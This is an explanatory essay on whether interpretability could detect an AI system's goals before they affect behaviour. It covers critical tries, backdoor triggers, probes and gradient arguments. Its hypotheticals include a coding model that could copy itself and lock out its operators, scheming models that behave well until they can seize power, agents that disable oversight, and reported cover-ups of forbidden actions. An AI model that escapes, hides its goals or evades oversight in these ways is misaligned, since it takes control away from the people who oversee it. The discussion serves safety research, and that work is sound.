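# Could interpretability reveal an AI system's goals before they have driven any behaviour?

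## What is the question, and why can behaviour not settle it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the numbers that make up a network and the numbers it computes as it runs. Most of this work explains something a network visibly does, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request. A more ambitious use of the same methods would be to find out what an AI system would pursue in situations it has never encountered.

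Suppose a company runs a language model as a software engineer on its own servers. The model writes code and fixes bugs. It has no access to the files that store it, the process that trains it, or the programs that monitor it, so in two years it has never had a real chance to take control of its own operation. The company's complete logs show no attempt to do so. Then somebody misconfigures a permission, and for one night the model could copy itself elsewhere and shut its operators out. The logs are consistent both with a model that would report the error and with one that would exploit it, because the two had no reason to act differently before that night.

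The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has explained why, in the case that matters most, nobody can safely find out by offering the model the chance and watching what it does. In that case, described in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity for good, and they might be motivated to do it once they can. If the first claim is true, people would be relying on the system's motives, and a system that failed a real test would disempower them permanently.

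Alignment researchers speak of a "first critical try". *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes this as the first time AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and its makers need it not to use that advantage. One system might hold the advantage alone, several might hold it only by coordinating, or many might hold it collectively by seeking power at around the same time with no contact between them. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever holding it alone, but he is less hopeful about avoiding the collective versions once superhuman agents work throughout the economy.

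Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the same difficulty in terms of inputs. Carlsmith calls an input safe if an AI could not succeed in going rogue on it, and dangerous if it could. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs, but they also need it to behave well on dangerous ones, where they cannot let it fail and then try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

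Having only a single critical try is sometimes not a problem. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. The moon landing worked the first time. Carlsmith is confident that a best friend, Bob, would not commit murder given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects remarks by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, who both object that talk of a single critical try understates the value of ordinary trial and error. Marks argues that AI systems may start to deceive before they are any good at it, which would give developers something to learn from.

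One of Carlsmith's examples shows how much developers could learn this way. Suppose they can never test a model on fans of the Miami Dolphins. They can set aside fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, check that the model behaves well the first time it meets each group, and reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. The argument about critical tries therefore rules out direct evidence but leaves plenty of indirect evidence. However, a real chance to take over differs from every safe test in that the model could succeed, which is also why developers can't safely test it.

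### What good conduct leaves open

Bob's record is convincing because few people can think of another explanation for it, whereas a trained model's record has several. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward in training is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. An agent that wants reward for its own sake would earn as much as possible. So would an agent that has a long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and seeks high reward because that will get it deployed, where it can pursue the aim. So would an agent with a collection of narrow habits, such as writing code to fit the known tests and flattering the user.

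All of these agents act alike in training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, explains why their differences still matter. Once deployed, the agent with the long-term aim has reason to disable oversight if it can, while the patchwork agent is unlikely to do something so unprecedented. Mallen and Shlegeris add a caution that is directly relevant to interpretability. By "motivation" they mean a way of predicting outputs from inputs, and they do not claim that the network contains any mechanism resembling a motive.

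Greater capability makes good conduct even less informative because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains, behaving well is often useful to a capable system with bad objectives. The reasoning that many models write before they answer used to offer some help, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

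Lindsey also says that AI systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is real evidence of how such systems behave when they have the opportunity, but it covers only the opportunities they have actually had. Breaking into a server during a task doesn't show what a model would do with lasting control over its own training.

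Developers could also stage an opportunity to go rogue, which Carlsmith calls a fake rogue option. If a model could not tell the fake from a real opportunity, it should treat them alike, and most of the difficulty would go away. But a capable model may well recognise the fake and wait for a real one. Some situations, such as a world after decades of further technical progress, are also much easier to recognise than to fake. Carlsmith concludes that developers cannot count on the method, though tools that directly edit a model's internal beliefs might one day make the fakes more convincing.

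Reading the network itself is appealing because its internals can be examined whether or not the system ever has occasion to use them, so somebody who could read a motive in them would not have to stage anything. Carlsmith has two doubts about how far this can go. The practical one is that high confidence would need a nearly exhaustive reading, and current methods are a long way from that. The deeper one is that very capable systems may think in concepts people cannot follow, or compute things that have no shorter explanation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adopts the pessimistic working assumption that people can neither inspect nor list the complete set of goals learned by a system trained with current techniques. That assumption is about the complete set, however, and finding one goal of a kind somebody already fears is a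 smaller job.

### The parts of a network and the tools for reading them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model does this calculation. A large model has many billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the input.

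Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it. If *h*ₗ is the stream on its way into layer *l*, and *f*ₗ is what that layer computes from it and from the streams at earlier tokens, then

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *f*ₗ.

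Since each layer's results reach later layers by this route, people who want to read a model often start with the stream.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The developers choose a loss *L*, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training examples. A computer works out how *L* would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

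*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights and *η* for the size of the step. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In the first and longest stage the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller and more deliberate set of examples.

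The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, which matters for hidden goals. If slightly changing part of the network would not affect any output that the developers score, the gradient for that part is zero, so the loss neither strengthens nor removes it.

The most common reading tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. To build one, researchers run the model on inputs whose answers they already know, such as a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and record an activation *h* for each. They then fit a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the formula also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use it. One way to check is steering, in which researchers add a multiple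 of some direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, and see how the output changes.

A feature is a direction in activation space that seems to stand for one concept. Researchers disagree about how to find features, or whether they need to. Many have thought that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so single neurons seem to respond to a mix of concepts. That would be a reason to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into a large set of features with only a few active at once. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people misread the early evidence for this mixing, and that most neurons are intelligible as they are, even in models with trillions of weights. If that is right, activations are easier to interpret, but a researcher who studies them still sees only what the network computes on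 the inputs someone chose to run.

### Dormant behaviours, generalised objectives and never-exercised goals

Talk of hidden goals tends to run together three things that differ in whether, and when, they have affected what a model does.

A dormant behaviour is one that a model was trained to produce, by reward or imitation, but that does not appear on ordinary inputs. Its trigger is the input condition that brings it out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears only when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Somebody who mentioned the books in a calmer tone should see nothing odd. Often the trigger is simply a fixed phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) considers an auditor who has received a fine-tuned model and wants to know what the phrase is. Even if the behaviour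 never appears in use, it occurred in the model's training examples, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to produce it.

A generalised objective is one that a system learns from some cases in training and also pursues in cases the training never included. The textbook example is a simple game-playing agent that learns to collect keys, because keys open the chests that earn it reward, and then keeps collecting keys and neglects the chests when the game changes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example comes close to the misgeneralisation that arguments for catastrophe need, that many of the examples use very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake. The point about simple systems is fair, but a model's explanation is evidence of what it knows and only indirectly of what it would pursue.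 Either way, the goal of collecting keys had already shaped the agent's moves throughout training, and the new levels only revealed that goal.

A never-exercised goal is a goal that has not affected any output, in training or since. Suppose the software engineer on the company's servers would prefer, if the matter ever came up, to run with nobody able to switch it off. Without this preference, the model would have written exactly the same words in training and in its two years of work.

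The condition that a goal has not yet driven any behaviour is strict, because behaviour includes answers to questions as well as actions. If a model has said in an interview that it would rather nobody could switch it off, that preference has already affected an output. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related gap, across a range of recent models, between the preferences they express and what they act to bring about. It acknowledges that these models might still pursue preferences nobody has measured, or pursue preferences in environments nobody has tried. Goals that have never driven behaviour, if there are any, would be among these untested cases.

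The strict condition also excludes the scheming model, which is the main source of worry. Such a model behaves well in training because it wants power later, so its goal has been driving its behaviour all along, even though its outputs look just like those of a model with decent motives. In principle, this makes the goal easier to detect in the model's activations, because it should leave traces there on ordinary inputs. The engineer's idle preference may leave no such traces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for motives that are always present but affect behaviour only in certain situations. It also suggests that propensities a model never exercises may atrophy. Philosophers' accounts differ on whether something that has never had any effect counts as a goal.

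Nearly all the experiments concern dormant behaviours and generalised objectives. This is hard to avoid, because experimenters can only score a detection method on a model whose hidden goal they already know. The practical way to get such a model is to train the goal in by rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour that goes with it. Audits, in which investigators search a model for an objective that nobody has described to them, usually rely on goals planted in the same way. So a method can do very well on everything researchers can test and still have no record on goals that never affected an output. The main issue is how much we can infer about those goals from the method's successes.

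The question has three parts. Does a goal that has never affected an output leave any trace in the weights or activations? Does a network contain any information about actions it has never been able to take? And if a researcher reported such a goal, what could confirm the reading when there is no behaviour to check it against?

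## Can something be a goal if it has never driven behaviour?

Suppose someone says that an AI software engineer wants to keep running, although this has never affected anything it did or wrote. They might mean that it would resist a shutdown if it could, that its network already contains some state that would make it resist, or that it would come to prefer resisting once it had the option. An inspector would look for something different in each case.

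You can have a desire without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the most widely held theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. Janet can want a yellow mango while she sits at home without one, because she would get one if it were more convenient. But if a disposition has never shown itself at all, it is less clear what makes it true that the agent has it.

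### Goals as predictions of conduct

One answer is that a goal is whatever best explains and predicts what a system does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a formal version of this idea by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is directed at a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it maximises the score. By this definition, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze has the goal of getting cheese, because assuming that goal predicts its turns. The same assumption would not predict the turns of a mouse that wandered at random, so that mouse would not have the goal.

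Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese from the maze. Every route is now equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks just like one that is only wandering. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives a system a score of zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty maze, so every way of moving through it counts as equally directed at cheese. Either way, the measure cannot distinguish a model with an idle wish to stay running from one without it, if neither has ever been able to affect whether it stays running.

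The remaining claim is about what the mouse would do in a maze that had cheese in it. This can be true before anyone puts the mouse in such a maze, but it matters which conditions the claim allows. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that if the triggering conditions are too broad, anyone who wants something will trivially have a disposition to bring it about, since they would do it if they could. The problem is worse with language models. Plenty of harmless models would resist a shutdown if they were first told to play a villain or retrained to resist. A useful claim about the engineer has to assume that the engineer's weights stay fixed and cover only inputs it might really meet.

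On this view, reading the network might help someone forecast the engineer's conduct, but there is no further fact about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard think goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well. They also question whether probes could find goals at all, since two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal workings, and a probe that succeeds on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might have learned to search for cheese while being aware only that it is after something yellow, so even a perfect reading of the mouse would not reveal that it was searching for cheese.

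To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, though they acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases might explain the failure.

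I doubt

 the experiment supports so broad a conclusion. Sorting data points is barely a goal, and different sets of weights can compute the same thing, so comparing raw weights across separately trained networks is a very hard way to read them. Somebody studying the software engineer would normally use one model's activations. The point about different internal workings is more serious, because it means that success on one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

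### Goals as states that take part in choosing

A more mechanical answer is that a goal is the criterion a system's machinery uses to select its actions. In a chess engine, this would be the function that scores positions, and in a thermostat, the temperature setting.

A thermostat set to 18 degrees in a house that never gets colder than 20 will never switch the heating on. It would behave the same way if it were set to 15, but anyone could still open the case and read the setting. The thermostat may even compare the room's temperature with the setting every minute, so that the setting is in constant use without ever affecting the heating. It might also have a separate holiday setting that it has never used because the owners have never gone away.

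In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction for neural networks. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given moment, and a network would encode them in its activations. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active, and a network would encode them in its weights. If the engineer's wish to keep running is like the everyday setting, it could show up in activations while the model fixes ordinary bugs. If it is like the holiday setting, an inspector would need either an input that activates it or a way to read it from the weights.

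Chalmers wants interpretability to recover propositional attitudes, which are attitudes like belief or desire towards a proposition such as "the operators will shut me down". Finding the concepts is not enough, because a network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition would not reveal the attitude, because a system can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. So a feature for shutdown in the engineer's activations would not by itself show whether the model wanted to avoid a shutdown, expected one, or was reading an email about one. Chalmers allows that a system without a mind can have goals in a broad sense, and counts the thermostat as an example.

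The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain move would win, and the new goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or the most significant ones, or those that match a query. Recording only occurrent attitudes would leave out the holiday setting, and a query would find it only if someone thought to ask about it.

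Training a probe to detect goals is also difficult because it requires knowing the right answers. Researchers could train probes to read the board state from the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello because they could see the board. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend this to goals without independent information about what the goals are, and nobody has a list of the engineer's true goals to train a probe on.

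This second answer still links goals to action. Chalmers thinks that desiring something plausibly means, in part, that a system will do what it believes will bring that thing about. But on this answer, the claim about what the system would do is based on a state that an inspector could, in principle, identify.

### Preferences made when the options appear

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been looking up a stored ranking, the two answers should have agreed. Work of this kind led psychologists to argue that people often construct a preference when asked, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct.

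The philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe is useful here. You probably have a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, which you have stored and can retrieve when you need it. Most people would also agree at once that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's discussion of tacit beliefs. But few had that thought stored, and most were only disposed to form the belief from other things they knew.

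Desires seem to divide in the same way. Ben may want new skates for months while mostly thinking about other things, and philosophers call this a standing desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers believe standing desires are only dispositions to generate desires. It also gives the reply that standing desires explain things. For example, Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already had a standing desire to try new teas. This is a good reply in Nora's case, but it doesn't help with a goal that has never been exercised, because that goal has not yet explained anything the system did.

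In a neural network, a stored preference and the machinery for constructing one would both be in the weights, so the difference has to lie in how the weights are organised. One possible test is whether someone could change the preference on its own. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but the change was fragile and didn't work when the question went from Rome to the tower. If an edit could remove the engineer's preference for staying switched on without affecting its other preferences, this would suggest that the network had stored that preference. If the preference changed only when someone altered how the model weighs its instructions against finishing a task, the model was probably just ready to form it.

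An inspector can find a preference in advance as a state only if the model has stored it. If the model instead constructs the preference when it meets the options, the inspector can find the machinery that does this and could try running it on hypothetical options. But the gambles suggest that the result may depend on how the options are described, and a real opportunity to escape shutdown may not look much like the inspector's version of it. Preferences about options a model has never met also seem more likely to be constructed, because training had no direct reason to store a separate preference that never affected a scored output.

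### The Weather Watchers and the early queen

Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers to show that desire does not require any disposition to act. They are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" (quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They might long for a sunny day without being disposed to do anything about it.

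The Weather Watchers have no goals if goals are just predictors of conduct. They also have none if a goal is a criterion for selecting actions, because they have no machinery for doing so. Strawson credits them with desires because they could still feel pleasure when the sun came out and displeasure when it didn't. This reason would help us decide whether an AI system has desires only if we knew whether it felt anything.

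*On Desire 2018. Part 19* also describes a reply by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who deny that the Weather Watchers desire anything. They hold that an agent desires something only if there is at least one kind of act it does not think is useless for bringing that thing about. The software engineer could easily meet this condition, since it may well know what somebody with the right permissions could do to prevent a shutdown. So a person can deny that the Weather Watchers have desires and still accept that the engineer has a goal that has never driven its behaviour, because the engineer already chooses between actions as it writes code and has only lacked one kind of opportunity.

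The blog post takes a middle position. The Weather Watchers' desires might exist, like a force that is always cancelled by an equal and opposite one, but we would have no reason to believe in them. Still, desires can persist when we can't see their effects, just as a magnetic field is still there after a compass breaks, and a new compass will show it. A reliable method for reading a neural network's goals could likewise reveal goals whose effects we can't see. We would need to have seen the method work before trusting it, as we have with compasses.

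Daniel Dennett's chess example presents the opposite difficulty, because the program behaves as if it had a goal that isn't written in its code. A designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but no such rule appeared anywhere in the program. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen.

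One possibility is that the program has a general rule for creating goals as it runs, such as bringing out the highest-rated piece whenever a certain situation arises. If that situation tends to arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the program will form the goal of bringing out the queen. Somebody who searched the program for queen-related goals before its first game would find none. This is a clear example of a constructed preference, though Cummins sets the case aside as boring.

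In another case, the program never forms the goal. It considers its weakest pieces first and moves on to stronger ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon. Or its opponents might be part of the cause, because they exploit its poor tactics until it can protect its knights only by moving the queen. Cummins compares this to driving directions made up only of left turns, right turns and numbers of houses to pass. You could understand two sets perfectly and still not know whether they led to the same house unless you followed them on the ground or on a map.

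A model could take control of a server without any internal state that represents taking control. It might just have a habit of removing whatever blocks its task, and the obstacle might be a safeguard. An engineer who inspected the model and correctly found no goal of seeking power could not rule this out.

### Does a state have to be in use to count?

Even a stored goal might not count as a goal if the content of a state depends on what the system does with it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

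The information criterion has a precise form. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activation. Then the information that one carries about the other is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A successful probe sets a lower limit on this amount.

This formula doesn't fit a standing goal very well. If the engineer always prefers to keep running, then "prefers to keep running" has the same value on every input, so there is no uncertainty to reduce, and both *H*(*Z*) and the information are zero. To apply the criterion, researchers need a property that varies, such as how strongly the model favours the option in front of it. A probe for an evaluative direction tries to predict how strong that preference is.

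The error criterion also needs some adjustment, because philosophers often say that beliefs should fit the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world fits them. A wish to keep running isn't false just because someone turns the model off, but the model could still misjudge how well an option would serve that wish. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the error criterion anyway, because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

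The use criterion poses the main difficulty for never-exercised goals. To test whether a system uses information about a property, Harding imagines changing an activation so that it carries less of that information but is otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. But if the task is everything the engineer did in its two years of work, removing the idle preference would change none of the outputs, because we defined a never-exercised goal as one that has not affected behaviour. With the task chosen this way, the criterion rules out such goals by definition.

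But Harding defines use relative to a task that the researcher picks, which need not be one the model was trained to do. If the task includes the night of the misconfigured permission, removing the preference might make a large difference. Harding also does not offer the criteria as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a chosen task.

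There is good reason to count a state as a goal before it has driven any behaviour, because a state can be usable without having been used, provided it is connected in the right way to working machinery. For example, a shop's price list may include an item nobody has ever bought. The entry is still a price, because the tills would read it in the same way as any other. The same number on a scrap of paper in the storeroom would not be a price, because the tills don't read it.

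An inspector could look for that connection. If a state about staying switched on had the same form as the states the engineer's network uses to rank ordinary options, and fed into the same later steps, that would be a reason to call it a goal. The evidence would still be indirect, because the network might handle a real chance to escape shutdown through a different mechanism. Running Harding's test on that case would mean giving the network the input, which might itself exercise the goal, if there is one.

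## Does a network hold anything about actions it has never been able to take?

The weights of the company's AI software engineer already determine how it would respond on the night of the misconfigured permission. Given that night's input, the network would compute a probability for every possible next token, including tokens that begin a report to the operators and tokens that begin an attempt to copy itself elsewhere. In this weak sense, every network holds something about every action, including those it has never been able to take. Someone who knows the training can make a reasonable guess at these probabilities if training on similar cases shaped them, but they could be almost anything if training never did.

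### What gradient descent leaves alone

As noted earlier, gradient descent leaves alone any weight that makes no difference to the outputs the developers score. In symbols, if *s* is the score a network gives to a training example, the gradient for a weight *w*ᵢ is a sum over all the examples:

∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = Σ (∂*L*/∂*s*)(∂*s*/∂*w*ᵢ).

For a weight that affects no example's score, the second factor is always zero, and so is the sum. If the engineer's preference for running without supervision depends entirely on such weights, this argument supports neither the hope that a long period of good conduct would have gradually removed the preference nor the fear that reward must have created it.

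Such a preference would have to come from somewhere else. Weights start as random numbers, and some of that randomness may survive. An earlier stage of training may have set the weights using inputs that later stages leave out. Many training methods also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, whatever the outputs are. The network may also handle the new case with mechanisms it developed for other cases.

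A system with only three weights shows how this works. It describes each option by three features, scores it as

*s* = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃,

and takes the option with the highest score. Say the first feature measures how much of the task an option completes, the second how long it takes, and the third how much control it gives the system over its own servers. No option in training gave it any control, so *x*₃ was always zero. The gradient for *w*₃ is a multiple of *x*₃, so that was always zero too. Training ends with *w* = (1, −0.5, 0.4), where 0.4 is simply the random number that *w*₃ started with.

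Now an option appears with features (0.5, 0.5, 2). It completes half the task, takes some time and gives the system a lot of control. It scores 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05. A familiar option that completes the whole task at once, (1, 0, 0), scores 1.0, so the system chooses the new option and takes control. If *w*₃ had started at −0.4, the new option would have scored −0.55 and the system would have chosen the familiar one. The two versions have the same training history and gave the same score to every earlier option.

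Weight decay can change the result. If it multiplies the third weight by 0.99 for 100 steps, 0.4 shrinks to about 0.15 and the new option scores about 0.54, well below the familiar one. Decay shrinks the other two weights as well, but they affect the loss, so gradient descent can restore them. The new option wins only while *w*₃ is above 0.375, so seven steps of decay would be enough to reverse the choice. Unexercised propensities could atrophy in this way, as Mallen and Shlegeris suggest they may. If each step removed only a thousandth as much, though, the same shrinkage would take about 100,000 steps. Even decay to zero wouldn't make the network refuse the new option, which would still score 0.25 on its first two features and beat any familiar option that scored less.

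The system's weights therefore determine how it will rank the new option before that option exists, even though nothing ever selected for that ranking. An inspector could work out the ranking in advance, but only by knowing how the system will encode the option. From the weight of 0.4, the inspector would learn that the system favours whatever the third feature measures, but could not learn from any record what that is, because the feature had always been zero. Even after reading every weight correctly, an inspector who wrongly guessed that an option to take control would be encoded as (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) would calculate a score of 0.29 and wrongly forecast that the system would be harmless.

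### When options share weights

Nobody hands a deep network its features. Its earlier layers compute them, using weights that all the options share, so training can change the score of an option that no training example includes. One small step of gradient descent on a training option *x* changes the score of an absent option *z* by approximately

Δ*s*(*z*) ≈ −*η* (∂*L*/∂*s*(*x*)) ∇*s*(*x*)·∇*s*(*z*).

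The dot product at the end measures how far the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. In the three-feature system it is *x*·*z*. For the familiar option (1, 0, 0) and the new option (0.5, 0.5, 2) it equals 0.5, so training on the familiar option changes the new option's score through the first feature. An option that offers only control, (0, 0, 2), has a dot product of zero with every training option, so training would not change its score.

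The gradient argument therefore fully applies only to the part of a preference that shares nothing with the training cases, and that part may be small in a large network. The closest counterpart to the third feature would be a neuron that is inactive on every training input and becomes active when the new option appears. In many networks, a neuron outputs max(0, *a*), where *a* is its total input. When *a* is negative, the output is zero and no gradient passes through the neuron, so training on those inputs cannot adjust its incoming weights. Many language models use smoother functions, whose gradients are seldom exactly zero but can be very small.

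Sharing partly helps an inspector, because the network extrapolates its response to a new option from options that somebody scored. But it also makes individual weights harder to interpret. Even if *w*₃ stays at 0.4, changes in the earlier layers can alter what the third feature responds to, so the same weight then multiplies something quite different.

Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, used simulated networks that chose both food and mates to test how far a preference in one kind of choice affects another. When Fuller selected the networks only for their food preference, they also came to favour mates of a similar colour, but the effect was small and inconsistent. It also didn't stop the two preferences from evolving separately when selection acted on both. These networks changed by simulated evolution, so the size of the effect may differ in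 networks trained by gradient descent. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a preference learned for one kind of option will reliably extend to another just because the same network handles both.

### Agents with forbidden moves

Game-playing agents provide an unusually clear case, because their programmers often rule out moves explicitly. The computer game Dota 2 has about 1.8 million possible actions, and most of them are impossible at any given moment. Buying an item, for example, requires enough gold. The agent's network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

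*p*ᵢ = exp(*l*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ).

Before this step, a mask replaces the logit of every illegal action with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how masking affects learning in an example with four actions. All four logits equal 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update pushes the logits in the direction (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The logits of the other three actions go down because raising one probability means lowering others. If the mask rules out the third action, the remaining three each have a probability of one third, and the direction becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), which leaves the third action's logit unchanged.

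Training therefore affects an action that the agent could have taken but didn't very differently from one that it could not have taken. In the example, if the update moves the logits the full distance, they become 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the mask were then lifted, the forbidden action, whose logit is still 1, would have a probability of about 23%, compared with 16% for each of the two legal actions that the agent passed over. The agent has learned nothing in favour of the forbidden action, which ranks above those two only because training lowered their logits. But an inspector could have read the forbidden action's logit before the mask was lifted.

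Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from trained agents. Their agents played a small strategy game in which a worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. The mask stopped an agent from giving orders to squares that held no unit it could command, or from attacking squares that held no valid target. The agents earned 40 points on maps of every size with the mask, but without it they earned 33.5 on the smallest map (16 squares) and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, with 576 squares, an unmasked agent wasted about 150 of up to 200 actions on squares with nothing to command.

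The agent still did far better than chance at choosing legal actions. On the largest map, typically only two squares held a unit it could command, so random choices would have been right about 0.3% of the time. The agent was right roughly a quarter of the time, probably because the mask changed from turn to turn. A square that was off limits on one turn became legal when the worker moved onto it, so training adjusted the scores for some of these squares, and the shared layers could apply what the agent had learned to other situations. Training would have taught the agent much less about an action that was always off limits. The illegal moves in the game also did nothing except waste a turn, so the experiment is a weak guide to what happens when an agent gains a new power.

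Another of their tests changed one detail of the training program. The mask still prevented the agents from taking illegal actions, but the program calculated each update from the unmasked probabilities. This lowered the logits of the illegal actions along with those of the other actions not taken, even though the agents never had the chance to take the illegal ones. On most maps these agents scored about as well as those updated from the masked probabilities. Somebody who saw only the finished agents at play could easily miss that training had directly shaped the logits of the illegal actions in this version but not in the other.

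### Values for actions missing from the data

Other agents learn by estimating values. The estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that an agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. After each experience, a standard method called Q-learning adjusts the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* (*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)).

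Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is the situation it has reached, *α* sets the size of the adjustment and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. The maximum covers every action *a*′ open to the agent in the new situation, including actions for which it has no data. Whatever value the network happens to give those actions can affect the values of actions the agent has tried.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. An agent that can act will often correct such an error by trying the overrated action and seeing the result, but one that learns from a fixed set of recordings never gets this correction. Taking the maximum makes the problem worse because it selects the most optimistic errors.

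Some agents keep their values in a simple table, with no weights shared between actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such an agent learns the optimal values for an imaginary world in which any action missing from the recordings ends the game immediately and gives a reward equal to that action's starting value. This starting value has the same role as the 0.4 in the three-feature system, except that here the agent treats it as a reward. If the value is high enough, the agent will choose its other actions to reach a state where it can take the untried one.

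They also ran three tests with neural networks controlling a simulated one-legged robot. In one, the learner used a million steps recorded from an agent that explored widely, and in another, a million steps from a trained expert. In the third, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them acted. In all three tests, the learner that couldn't act did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The learner with the expert's recordings soon began to choose actions unlike the expert's because it overrated those actions, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar problems in several Atari games, where methods that ignored extrapolation error had unstable value estimates and performed poorly.

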